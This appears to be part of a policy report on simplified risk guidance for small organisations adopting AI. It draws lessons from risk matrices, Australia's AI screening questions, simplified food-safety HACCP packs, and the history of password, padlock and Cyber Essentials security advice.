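Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were generally much rarer, which is the pattern Cox warned about. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. The researchers found such a reversal only after adding data points generated from a fitted curve. They would keep the matrix as a way to start a discussion, provided nobody treats the rating as the decision.

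Better labels can help people read a matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran an online experiment with 1,273 members of the British public, using matrices in which each level was five times the one before. People who saw the levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 answered an average of 10.39 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5. Even with the better labels, which cost nothing to add, people got about four in ten comparisons wrong.

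A risk matrix can miss a serious risk when its probability is split between severity categories. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a weather matrix that triggers a warning when any single category has at least a 10% chance. If moderate, severe and extreme weather each have a 9% chance, there is no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. An 11% chance of moderate weather, with no chance of anything worse, does trigger a warning. Taggart and Wilke make the categories overlap, so forecasters estimate the chance of "moderate or worse" and then of "severe or worse". A guide for charities could do the same by asking how likely a loss of at least £10,000 is, instead of a loss between £10,000 and £20,000.

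Krisper and Wall would prefer to replace matrices with numerical estimates. Wall's example, on earthquake damage, needs engineers, cost analysts and a computer simulation, which a village charity lacks. But a charity can roughly guess how often something will happen and what it will cost, then multiply the two. The guesses may be poor, but placing a risk on the charity's matrix requires similar guesses and then discards some of their detail.

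Wall also argues that likelihood and severity aren't enough for a decision, which also depends on how strongly the organisation wants to avoid each loss. The person who colours the cells of the matrix has to make that judgement, so if a guide comes with the matrix already coloured in, its author has made it for the charity.

### Three uses of AI and Australia's seven questions

Australia's National AI Centre avoids ratings in its *AI screening tool* (2025), which accompanies its wider guidance. The tool has seven yes-or-no questions about a proposed use of AI, and a single yes means the use may need closer oversight. The Centre kept the same seven questions in the current version, *AI screening questions* (2026), and stresses on the questionnaire's web page that there are "no scores or automatic outcomes".

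The table shows how three small organisations might answer. They are the housing charity, a restaurant whose booking chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model, and an adult walking club whose leader uses a purpose-built AI route planner to predict whether rivers are safe to cross.

| Question, in brief | Charity's assistant | Booking chatbot | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it handle personal or confidential information? | Yes | Yes | No |
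| 2. Does it respond freely to users without meaningful oversight? | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Does it act alone at scale, or would it be hard to control? | No | No | No |
| 4. Does it support decisions about vulnerable people? | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Is the area regulated, or could there be legal effects? | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Would harm be hard to contest, reverse or redress? | Yes | No | Probably no |
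| 7. Does it have many purposes, or is it easy to adapt? | Yes | Yes | No |

The tool correctly flags the charity's assistant, since a wrong date could make a vulnerable client lose a payment. It also flags the booking chatbot, which is the National AI Centre's example of a use that needs less attention. The chatbot takes names and phone numbers, varies its replies and uses a general-purpose model, all of which are covered by the examples under questions 1, 2 and 7. Question 7 alone would flag a plumber's use of ChatGPT to shorten an advertisement. If the tool flags nearly every use, the owner still doesn't know which one to look at first.

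The route planner is the most dangerous of the three, because a wrong prediction could lead to someone drowning. Only question 6 is likely to reveal this danger. A careful leader would answer yes because death is irreversible, but a leader thinking of the examples under the question (damaged relationships, reputation, lost opportunities and "irreversible actions") could easily answer no. None of the seven questions mentions physical injury. DSIT's abandoned draft was better here because it included a question on whether the organisation assesses effects on "physical or psychological wellbeing".

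The Centre could fairly reply that a screening tool should flag too much, because missing a danger that could kill someone is worse than having a short, needless conversation. The Centre also invites organisations to adapt the questions, and presents the tool as a first step before a full risk assessment. But an organisation that answers no seven times continues with its standard procedures for adopting AI, which a walking club is unlikely to have. After a yes, the advice is to consult senior leadership or a governance committee, but in a four-person charity the senior leader may be the person filling in the form.

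The Centre could fix most of this by adding the question "Could a wrong answer injure someone?" and limiting question 7 to systems that staff or customers might realistically use for something riskier. Counting the yes answers would not help, because the chatbot would still score three and the route planner at most one.

### Separate paths for different users

Many respondents to the British consultation proposed separate sets of questions, depending on an organisation's size and what it does with AI. ICAEW wanted the form to start with whether the organisation uses third-party tools. Luke Farley of BCS pointed out that people who use chat apps have different needs from those who build or fine-tune models. DSIT's draft already had one branch, but it would have let organisations that develop no AI skip only the four questions on development data, leaving them up to 50 others to answer.

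An organisation's role determines what it can control, and its size affects who is available to answer and how many systems they must track. Neither shows how much harm a mistake could do. Every path should therefore start with the same question: "What is the worst thing that could happen to someone if the system is wrong and nobody notices?" After that, the paths could differ roughly as follows.

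| Organisation | What its path would need to ask |
|---|---|
| Small, uses a ready-made chat tool | What must staff never paste into it? Who checks an answer before anyone relies on it? What was the last error they found? |
| Small, has connected a bought system to customers or records | The same, plus: What does the system read, and what can it do without approval? How many errors get past the checks? Who can switch it off, and how would work continue? |
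| Larger, uses several bought systems | Who is responsible for each system? Which uses have staff started without approval? What training have the people overseeing them had? What level of error would make you stop? |
| Any size, builds or fine-tunes systems | Where did the data come from? How do error rates differ between groups of people? What has changed since the last test? What do you tell customers about known faults? |

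Most of these questions need a sentence or a number, so DSIT could not have rated the answers automatically. But a trustee or an outside adviser could read a page of them in a few minutes and see where the organisation had no answer.

Organisations would also have to choose the right path, and some would later need to switch. A charity might start with a chat tool and six months later let it read the charity's inbox, without anyone thinking of this as a new system. The shortest path therefore needs one more question, which someone should answer again whenever the tool gains a feature: "Is it now connected to your email, files or customers?" If the answer is yes, the charity should move to the second path.

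## Removing the hazard analysis: the case of food safety

An organisation that receives a ready-made set of controls does not have to look at its own risks, as it would when filling in a questionnaire. Food regulators have offered such sets to small kitchens and shops since about 2005, and researchers have studied some of the results.

### Seven principles and one curry

The method that regulators simplified is HACCP, which the Pillsbury Company developed in the 1960s to keep astronauts' food safe. Ricci, Chemaly and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments*, an expert opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), list its seven principles. Suppose a café cooks a chicken curry in the afternoon, chills it overnight and reheats it for lunch. The principles would work roughly like this:

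1. **Analyse the hazards.** The owner lists what could go wrong at each step. Raw chicken may carry *Salmonella*, a bone fragment may stay in the meat, cleaning fluid may splash into the pan, and a customer may be allergic to the nuts in the sauce. The owner then judges which of these hazards are significant.
2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the steps where a control is essential to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because no earlier step kills the bacteria.
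3. **Set critical limits.** Each critical control point needs a measurable limit, such as 75°C in the centre of the largest piece of chicken.
4. **Monitor.** The cook puts a thermometer into every batch.
5. **Correct.** If the thermometer shows 68°C, the cook leaves the pan on the heat and measures again.
6. **Verify.** From time to time, someone checks that the thermometer is accurate and that the cooks are using it.
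7. **Keep records.** The café writes down the temperatures, the corrections and the checks on the thermometer.

Most of the work is routine once somebody has set the limits, but setting them takes a knowledge of microbiology that few cafés have. European law has nevertheless required nearly all food businesses to have procedures based on HACCP since 2006. Ricci and colleagues explain that small businesses struggle because their owners mostly give instructions by word of mouth, may be unable to spare an employee for a three-day course, and see little point in documenting what they can check by looking. In extreme cases, the plan becomes a box-ticking exercise.

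A small business can often meet its legal duties by following an officially recognised hygiene guide instead of writing a formal HACCP plan, according to *Assessment of Food Hygiene Non-Compliance and Control Measures*, a study of inspections in southern Italy.

### What a small kitchen receives instead

In the UK, a café can use the Food Standards Agency's *Safer Food Better Business for Caterers*, a free pack based on HACCP. The agency left out the words "HACCP" and "hazard" because it regards them as jargon. The pack's four main headings, often called the four Cs, are cross-contamination, cleaning, chilling and cooking. The agency currently lists 22 sheets under these headings, and others on management.

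To make the curry, the café would use the sheets on separating foods, cooking safely, chilling hot food and reheating. A typical sheet has a column of safety points, a column headed "Why?" and a column where the owner ticks a box or describes what the café does. The back of the sheet has instructions for when something goes wrong. The owner signs a diary every day to confirm that staff followed the methods, adds details only if something unusual happened, and reviews the entries every four weeks.

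The agency has therefore carried out almost all of the first two principles for the café. It has relaxed the third by setting many limits that a cook can check by eye. Dawkins (2015), in *Factors Constraining the Implementation of Hazard Analysis*, contrasts the pack's test for cooked meat, that the juices run clear, with professional guidance that specifies 75°C. The pack keeps the remaining principles in a lighter form, as checks, corrections, reviews and a diary.

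The pack also keeps the reasons for its rules, which the shortened AI guidance often leaves out. Staff who have had vomiting or diarrhoea must stay away until they have had no symptoms for 48 hours, and the "Why?" column explains that they can still carry harmful bacteria during that time. A manager who knows this is less likely to call someone back early because they feel better.

### The European method in a butcher's shop

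EFSA's panel took a different approach. The European Commission had asked it for a method suited to five kinds of small shop: butchers, grocers, bakers, fishmongers and ice cream shops. Ricci and colleagues describe both the classical analysis and a simplified one. For a butcher, the two compare as follows.

| Step | Classical method | Simplified method |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the work | Draw a flow diagram of everything that enters and leaves, describe each stage and add a floor plan | Adapt a ready-made flow diagram |
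| Identify hazards | Name them, such as *Salmonella* on poultry, veterinary drug residues and bone fragments in fillets | Mark yes or no at each stage for four groups: biological, chemical, physical and allergen |
| Find what affects them | Analyse how each hazard survives, grows or gets into the food | List activities that matter, such as failing to chill meat or to separate raw from cooked |
| Rank them | Rate each hazard's likelihood and severity | Skip this step |
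| Choose controls | Use basic hygiene for low-ranked hazards, and critical control points where high-ranked ones need them | Choose from 13 basic hygiene measures |
| Monitor and record | Measure and record at every critical control point | Check most things by eye, and mainly record temperatures and problems |

According to EFSA's *Food safety*, a news item about the proposal, retailers don't need detailed knowledge of specific hazards. A butcher has to know that the delivery may contain a biological hazard, but doesn't need to know that it might be *Campylobacter*.

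The completed table for the butcher's shop has nine stages and four groups of hazard, and 33 of its 36 boxes are marked "yes", so a butcher could learn very little from them about where to be most careful. The useful information is in the next two columns, which pair "failure to chill properly" with measures on temperature, equipment maintenance and working methods.

Ricci and colleagues consider the simplified method "equally effective" because ranking the hazards would not change how the five kinds of shop control them. In the classical method, the ranking determines whether a hazard needs a critical control point or only basic hygiene. After analysing the shops, the panel concluded that basic hygiene could control all their hazards. A butcher who sells raw meat, for instance, has no practical way to remove the bacteria reliably, because the customer does the cooking. The butcher can only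 keep the meat cold, clean the equipment and separate raw from cooked food, and would do all of that whatever the ranking. Skipping the ranking also avoids the errors that risk matrices produce.

This applies less clearly to a business that cooks, because heat kills bacteria and so cooking looks like a critical control point. The panel classed cooking as a basic hygiene measure but kept the limits, monitoring and records, so here the method removes the term "critical control point" more than the control itself.

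The panel judged the simplified method "equally effective" after reviewing and discussing research, but did not test it in shops. The simplified version can also be demanding. Its suggested checks for cleaning include monthly microbiological testing, which a two-person butcher's shop might find harder than identifying *Salmonella* as a hazard.

*Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments and food donations* (Koutsoumanis, Allende et al., 2018) extended the panel's method to restaurants, pubs, caterers, supermarkets, distribution centres and food donation. The panel had to widen the measure on temperature control and add four new ones, including rules for freezing donated food and dividing up its remaining shelf life. A butcher's controls would not have been enough for donated food, which may be close to its use-by date and pass through several organisations. The panel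 said that small suppliers of hospitals and other places with vulnerable customers should still use full HACCP. It also recommended that national authorities monitor how the method works in practice and report back to the Commission.

### What the evaluations measured

Dawkins, a food safety enforcement officer in the London borough of Camden, inspected 511 small and medium-sized food businesses in the three highest of five risk categories between 2003 and 2005, and interviewed their owners or managers. In the second-highest category, 7% of businesses fully complied with the duty to analyse hazards, and none did in the other two. Among businesses that didn't comply, 73% blamed a lack of practical guidance, 71% the terminology and 17% the cost. Only 6% called hazard analysis a waste of time, but others may have been reluctant to say so to an inspector.

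Researchers at the University of Salford developed the British pack to overcome problems like these. J. F. Taylor's 2005 thesis, *Application of HACCP principles in the independent restaurant sector*, describes interviews at 25 restaurants about their practices and a later trial of the pack in 50 randomly selected restaurants. It reports that knowledge, attitudes and behaviour improved, and that traditional checks by sight and other senses were valid. Every restaurant in the trial also had a mentor, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pack.

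In *Understanding and managing risk*, J. Z. G. Taylor (2007) followed 22 caterers in north-west England for longer. Interviews before the pack was ready identified 21 barriers to managing food safety, such as complex jargon. Six months and three years after the caterers started using the pack, further interviews and document checks again showed better knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. But only managers still in post could take part, and they may have been the better organised ones. Both theses also came out of the project that created the pack.

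In 2006 Dawkins tested a similar approach in Camden. He invited 274 higher-risk businesses to a free coaching session of two and a half hours on the four Cs and the consequences of breaking the law. Ninety-two attended, and 78 also had a follow-up visit about a month later. They received ready-made record sheets, a generic safety plan and signs in the staff's main language. The sessions concentrated on controls and gave less attention to analysis. Afterwards, 90% of the 78 businesses had better risk scores, and Dawkins sorted them into four groups:

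| | Effective controls in place | Effective controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards analysed | 26 (33%) | 6 (8%) |
| Hazards not analysed | 40 (51%) | 6 (8%) |

Under the official criteria, only the first 26 complied. Dawkins argues that the 40 with controls but no analysis should also count as safe. His figures partly support this, since 81% of the businesses that had analysed their hazards had effective controls, compared with 87% of those that hadn't. In this small group, analysis made no visible difference to whether a business had effective controls on the day of the visit.

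The improvement itself is less certain. The businesses had chosen to attend, and the person who coached them also scored them. There was no comparison group, and many of the businesses had been selected because their earlier scores were bad. Some of those would probably have improved anyway.

The largest of the later studies comes from Piedmont in Italy. The region allowed some small businesses to replace critical control points with good hygiene, record only problems and send fewer samples to a laboratory. Between 2014 and 2017 it also ran 12 courses for food businesses and four for inspectors, consultants and technicians. For *Hazard perception and possibility of simplifying food safety management systems*, Ceballos, Vercellino and colleagues (2020) carried out 283 telephone interviews with randomly selected meat and dairy businesses, about half in 2015 and the rest in 2017.

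The share of businesses that knew simplification was possible rose from 41% to 63%. The share that had simplified rose from 47% to 69% among meat businesses and stayed just under 70% among dairies. More than nine in ten of those that had simplified saw it as a real opportunity to reduce their burden. Ceballos and colleagues, like Dawkins, had no comparison group, and several of them had helped to run the training.

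Knowledge of hazards didn't improve. The share of meat businesses that named a biological hazard fell from 86% to 68%, and of dairies from 64% to 45%. In 2017 many gave a cause instead, such as a break in the cold chain. Naming a cause is a poor answer under classical HACCP, but it is close to what EFSA's method requires a shopkeeper to know. About 80% of the businesses had an outside consultant write their safety system, so most owners had probably never done the analysis that the region was now letting them skip.

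These studies show that simplified methods can increase uptake and probably improve day-to-day practice, but none of them measured whether fewer customers fell ill. Even an evaluation of full HACCP may not measure this. For *Evaluation of the HACCP System in a University Canteen*, Osimani, Aquilanti and colleagues (2013) spent five years auditing the canteen and testing its meals, equipment and staff's hands for bacteria. Those tests are more closely related to illness than a risk score is, but they don't measure illness itself.

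A small study could hardly detect an effect on illness. Suppose one small kitchen in 50 causes a recorded illness each year, and a pack halves that rate. Among Camden's 78 businesses, the expected number of illnesses would fall from about 1.6 to 0.8 a year, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Inspection records and outbreak figures cover many more kitchens, but they have other problems.

### What falls outside the headings

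A kitchen that does something unusual gets less help from a pack written for typical ones. If a café starts cooking chicken slowly at 60°C, the meat needs about 45 minutes at that temperature, and steam is no longer a useful sign that it is done. In an older edition of its pack, the Food Standards Agency told businesses they could manage without a temperature probe unless their methods differed from those in the pack. The current edition refers more complex businesses to an online tool called MyHACCP, where they do the hazard analysis themselves.

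Even an ordinary kitchen can change its menu. Currò (2024), in *Behind the scenes of taste*, notes that new bakery and pastry products, including those developed for health-conscious customers, often bring different hygiene risks. The British pack has a sheet for checking the menu, and owners are supposed to update their methods when the food changes. But reviewing was the part of hazard analysis that Camden's businesses did worst. No business in the highest or third-highest risk category did it correctly, and only 7% in the second-highest did. When Dawkins asked how they knew their precautions were working, half of those in the third-highest category said that customers hadn't complained.

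The four Cs also suit bacteria better than other hazards. In Camden, at least 96% of businesses in each risk category recognised microbiological hazards, but no more than 28% recognised chemical ones. Dawkins surveyed them before coaching anyone, so the pack can't have caused the difference, but a pack organised around the four Cs won't do much to correct it. Limiting acrylamide, a harmful chemical that can form when food bakes at high temperatures, even requires the opposite of the usual advice to cook food thoroughly. The agency now has a separate sheet on acrylamide and one on allergens, which it added to the pack later.

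Broad hazard groups can hide differences that matter in an emergency. EFSA's method records both *Salmonella* and *Bacillus cereus* as a "yes" for biological hazards. Thorough cooking kills *Salmonella*, but *Bacillus cereus* can grow in cooked rice and leave a toxin that reheating may not destroy. Someone who has learned only that heat makes food safe might reheat rice that had been left out all afternoon. The British pack reduces this risk with a sheet on foods that need extra care, which in effect restores a little of the hazard analysis.

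### Whether the comparison holds for AI

The case for copying these methods is strongest where many organisations use AI for the same narrow task, such as taking restaurant bookings or writing up the minutes of a meeting. Experts could analyse each use once and publish a short sheet of controls, as EFSA's panel did for butchers. Repeating that analysis would mostly waste each restaurant's time.

The comparison with food safety weakens when the AI system changes. A butcher's fridge works the same way from one month to the next, and raw chicken carries much the same bacteria. The supplier of an AI assistant can replace the model behind it overnight, so a charity that found few false dates in March can't assume the same in June.

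Open-ended uses are a bigger difficulty. A butcher who wants to start smoking meat has to buy a smoker, and that is a natural moment to review the hazards. An employee with a general-purpose chatbot can move from shortening an advertisement to assessing a tenant's complaint by typing a different sentence. A sheet for advertisements would not cover the complaint, and the employee may not notice that anything has changed.

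There is also no settled list of AI hazards for experts to work through, since even the MIT list has grown since 2024. Grouping the hazards would not solve this, because a group is useful only if the same controls work for everything in it. The butcher can treat *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* alike because chilling, cleaning and separation help with both. Hazards grouped as "unreliable output" need different controls, because fact-checking would catch a made-up deadline for claiming a benefit but miss a ranking that puts older job applicants last.

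A supporter of short packs could reply that small organisations won't do the analysis these packs are being compared with. In Camden, hardly any business complied fully, even though the law required hazard analysis and inspectors enforced it. The food hazards changed too, and regulators dealt with acrylamide by adding a sheet. An AI pack could likewise cover a few common tasks, expand as experts learned more, and refer everything else to a specialist. EFSA's panel already does something similar when it excludes suppliers of hospitals.

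This reply is a convincing reason to publish short AI packs, and the Camden results suggest that organisations can put sensible controls in place without doing a hazard analysis. But the pack's users have to notice when it no longer covers what they do, and Camden's businesses were worst at reviewing their own practices. Waiting for complaints would work even less well for AI, because a client who misses a payment after getting an invented deadline from a charity's AI assistant may never learn that the deadline was false.

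An AI pack should therefore state its limits on the same sheet as its controls. The first five rows below apply the British food pack's headings to the housing charity from the earlier examples, and the sixth adds a new heading.

| Heading | Entry for the charity's assistant |
|---|---|
| Safety point | Check every benefit deadline against the government's website before sending the reply. |
| Why? | The assistant can invent a date that looks right, and the client could lose a payment. |
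| How do you do this? | Who checks, and on which web page? |
| What to do if things go wrong | Contact the client the same day and write down what happened. |
| How to stop this happening again | Copy dates from the website instead of correcting the assistant's. |
| When this sheet is not enough | The assistant starts sending replies itself, staff give it a new task, or the supplier changes the model. |

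Staff will know about the first two changes in the last row, but they may not hear about a new model. The charity could look for signs of one by asking the assistant the same ten questions every month and comparing its answers with the correct ones, much as a café checks its thermometer. This would catch only large changes. If the assistant started getting one answer in five wrong, the test would show at least one error about 89% of the time. If it got one in 50 wrong, the test would show no errors about 82% of the time, so someone would still have to check every deadline.

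## Giving rules without reasons: the case of computer security

The British food pack has a column headed "Why?" next to its rules, but popular advice on computer security has mostly given no reasons. Two of its best-known rules, on choosing passwords and on looking for a padlock in the browser, started as sensible answers to particular threats. Both lost the conditions that made them work, and experts later had to withdraw them.

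### Passwords: from a calculation to a habit

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote eight pages on passwords for people who designed government log-in systems. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, he looked for data to base his advice on but found none, and he was under pressure to finish. NIST published his work in June 2004 as an appendix to its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*.

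The main threat in the appendix is an attacker who guesses passwords at the log-in screen. Burr estimated the difficulty in bits, each of which doubles the number of guesses needed. The first character of a password that someone makes up adds 4 bits and each of the next seven adds 2, so an eight-character password has 18. A rule requiring capitals and symbols adds 6 bits, and rejecting dictionary words adds up to 6 more, for a total of 30 bits, or about a billion guesses.

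At one of NIST's security levels, an attacker's chance of guessing a password over its lifetime had to stay below 1 in 16,384, which allows about 65,000 guesses. In one of the guideline's examples, the system locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses and makes people change their passwords every two years, so an attacker gets at most 4,380 guesses (6 × 365 × 2), well within the limit. Without the lock, an attacker who could test a billion passwords a second would need about one second to find the password.

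The rule on capitals and symbols was only one part of a design that also had a lock and a dictionary check. The appendix included a warning that people would often put the extra characters at the beginning or end, so the benefit would probably be modest.

The popular version kept the parts that users could see and dropped the lock, the dictionary check and the warning. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) describes the widely adopted advice as using a range of characters and changing the password every 90 days. Sophos News (2017) calls the appendix "oft-mangled".

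Changing a password every 90 days does little against guessing. An attacker who can make 540 guesses in 90 days gets fewer tries at each password, but has eight passwords to guess at over two years, so the overall chance of getting in hardly changes. Regular changes can cut off someone who has already stolen a password, as long as the new one is unrelated to the old one. The popular rule left out that condition, and many people just changed "Autumn24!" to "Winter24!".

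Zhang, Monrose and Reiter measured the effect of forced password changes in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 old university accounts. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew the previous password could find the next one within five guesses. NIST later added that people choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to replace them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its password guidance in 2015, and NIST's 2017 rewrite took largely the same approach, according to Bentham's Gaze, a security blog. Burr, by then retired, said he regretted much of what he had done. In 2017 NIST advised that systems "should not" require regular password changes, and its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibited them from doing so.

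| Popular rule | NIST's current rule for log-in systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mix capitals, numbers and symbols | Require no mixture, but at least 15 characters, or eight if there is a second check such as a code | People add the symbols in predictable places |
| Change it every 90 days | Force a change only if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password | People make small changes to the old one |
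| None | Reject common or leaked passwords and explain why | Attackers try these first |
| None | Limit failed attempts | The attacker gets few guesses |
| None | Store passwords in a form that makes each guess costly | A thief who steals the stored file can ignore the limit on attempts |

The corrected advice could lose its conditions too. "You no longer need to change your password" is wrong for someone whose password has leaked. A small firm that turns off regular password changes in old software, without a limit on failed login attempts or a list of banned passwords, has adopted only the easiest part of NIST's advice.

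### What the padlock was for

The padlock dealt with a different threat, such as someone on a café's wi-fi who reads or alters what a customer sends to a bank. It showed that the browser had encrypted the connection and checked a certificate for the address in the address bar. The browser couldn't tell whether the owner of that address was honest, so the customer still had to check that the address was the bank's.

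The advice to "look for the padlock" did not explain that the padlock only indicates a secure connection to the site. A missing padlock was a good reason not to type in a password, but many people took its presence as a reason to trust the site. A criminal could register an address that looked like the bank's and get a valid certificate for it. A customer who followed the advice would then send their password to the criminal over a secure connection.

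During the 2010s certificates became free and easy to obtain. PhishLabs, a security firm, found the padlock on 49% of phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords and other details) in the third quarter of 2018, and on 84% in the last quarter of 2020. Honest sites were adopting encryption at the same time, so the rise doesn't prove that criminals were exploiting the advice, but people could no longer use the padlock to tell phishing sites from honest ones.

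In June 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon. Google reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its research correctly understood the icon. That September it replaced the icon in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings symbol, but continued to warn people about unencrypted sites.

Both corrections moved work from people to software. The log-in system now rejects weak passwords, and the browser warns about a missing protection instead of displaying a padlock that people misread. People who write AI guidance can't redesign a chatbot, but they can avoid recommending signs that are as easy to misread as the padlock. For example, "check that the answer gives a source" would be a poor rule, because a real link can lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. "Open the source and find the sentence" is about as short, and it tells people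 to check that the page supports the answer.

### Too many good rules

Adding a reason and a condition to every rule makes guidance longer, and the public already gets more security advice than anyone could follow. For *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (2017), Reeder, Ion and Consolvo asked more than 200 security experts for the three most important things they would tell someone who wasn't good with technology, and got 152 different pieces of advice. Most were sensible, but the experts didn't agree on which mattered most.

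In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020), Redmiles, Warford and colleagues identified 374 distinct recommendations in 1,264 documents and asked 1,586 users and 41 security professionals to assess them. Users generally found the advice at least somewhat clear and practical, so difficult wording was not the main problem.

The professionals judged 89% of the recommendations effective, and between them they placed 118 among the top five things they would tell users to do. Redmiles and colleagues call this a crisis of prioritisation. A user who adopted one of these each week would need more than two years to adopt them all.

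These are opinions about effectiveness, not measurements. An expert who considers measures one at a time will usually approve each, since most help a little. Ranking them requires knowing how often each kind of attack happens and how many attacks each measure would stop. Cyber Essentials, the British scheme mentioned earlier, started from those questions.

### Five controls against 200 vulnerabilities

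Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, describes how the scheme began. A forerunner of the NCSC investigated attacks on several large organisations and found that one or more of just five controls would have stopped them from progressing. The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 with those five:

- firewalls, which block unwanted connections from the internet
- secure configuration, such as removing software and services that nobody needs
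- access control, which limits what each account can reach
- malware protection
- prompt installation of security updates

An organisation gets the basic certificate by completing a self-assessment, which an outside assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) describes a government-funded study at Lancaster University. The researchers picked 200 software flaws at random from the 2013 and 2014 lists in a public catalogue, replacing any that were unsuitable. They then judged whether the five controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw, and double-checked the results.

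They also interviewed four small firms (in finance, specialist science, web development and hotels) to see which flaws applied to real networks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, later reported the results for the 137 flaws that affected at least one of the firms.

| Result with all five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 that affected the four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
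| Partly stopped | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Missed | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

All the missed flaws were built into hardware or software that nobody could repair with an update, so the only remedy was to replace the product. For 59 of the 61 partly stopped flaws in the full sample, the supplier had yet to release a fix, and the firm would stay exposed until it was released.

Installing updates helped with 87.5% of the 200 flaws, while malware protection helped with only 10%. But in the researchers' small survey of 17 firms, updating was the least common of the security measures, and only a little over half had it in place. A short list of familiar measures can therefore still be useful, because it can point people to one they are neglecting.

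The researchers worked out these results on paper, without attacking the four networks, and assumed almost perfect use of the controls. They considered only remote attacks that use widely available tools on known flaws. They excluded dishonest employees, targeted attacks and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The second paper uses the same 200 flaws as the first, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

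A case in the 2015 report shows how a rule can fail when the user doesn't know its purpose. Some Lenovo laptops came with a program called Superfish, which let attackers impersonate secure websites. Ordinary system updates didn't remove it, so owners had to run a separate tool from Lenovo. The researchers counted the rule on updates as a complete fix for this flaw, provided the person in charge knew about it. Someone who had learned only to click "install updates" would have remained exposed.

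The University of Bristol study *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 45 real breaches and looked for points where a control could have protected the organisation. The five controls worked well against the first stage of most attacks. Once an attacker was inside, organisations also needed measures such as backups, staff awareness and monitoring, none of which is among the five.

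### A summary that lost the word "partly"

The Lancaster findings were then shortened in the same way as the password rules. The researchers wrote in their summary that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws in the firms they interviewed, but explained that about a third were only partly mitigated. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reported that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws. The correct figures for the full sample are 65.5% fully mitigated and 96% at least partly mitigated.

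The evaluation reports the second paper's detailed results correctly, so a careful reader can notice the problem. But in the section on value for money, DSIT describes the controls as stopping "up to 99%" of internet vulnerabilities. A business owner who read only that line would have no reason to worry about the weeks before a supplier releases a fix.

### What the official evaluation measured

For the evaluation, the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. It did not try to count the attacks the controls had prevented, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them.

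Of the certificate holders surveyed, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85% thought the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident in their own understanding. DSIT says they were probably overconfident, and the certificate holders could have been too.

They also thought they would probably have put the controls in place anyway. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average likelihood ranged from 8.4 for updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If that is right, the certificate mainly confirmed what they were already doing. But some interviewees said certification had revealed gaps. One large business learned that 500 to 600 of its machines were reaching the end of their supported life.

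The survey doesn't suggest that a short list of controls makes people complacent once they have the certificate. About three quarters of certificate holders had taken further measures beyond the five controls. On average, they rated their worry about a successful attack in the next year at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate. However, more cautious organisations may have been more likely to apply in the first place.

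Meeting a longer standard didn't guarantee the basics either. The survey included 53 organisations that were certified to the much more extensive ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The group is small, and a firm can limit an ISO certificate to part of its business, but the result is a reason not to assume that a fuller document covers everything in a shorter one.

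The scheme still misses most small firms. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (CyberSmart, 2026), from a company that sells certification, compares the 46,245 basic certificates issued in the year to June 2026 with the number of British employers. It puts coverage at about 52% of large employers but only 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. A very small firm may be able to understand five controls, but it still needs time, money and a reason to apply.

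### What the insurance figures can show

The government's main evidence that the scheme works comes from insurance claims. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim. A year later the figure for certified organisations was 80%, and since 2024 it has been 92%. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, presents the 92% as "proving it works".

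The data come from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. DSIT said the earlier 80% figure came from comparing certified organisations with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. This avoids comparing policies that cover different things, but the two groups may still differ in other ways.

Organisations choose whether to apply for a certificate, and those with good security pass more easily. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms and careless ones make five, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified firms and 30% of the others are careful, certified firms make 1.4 claims per 100 and the others make 3.8. Certified firms then make 63% fewer claims because more of them are careful (a selection effect), even though the certificate has no effect in this example.

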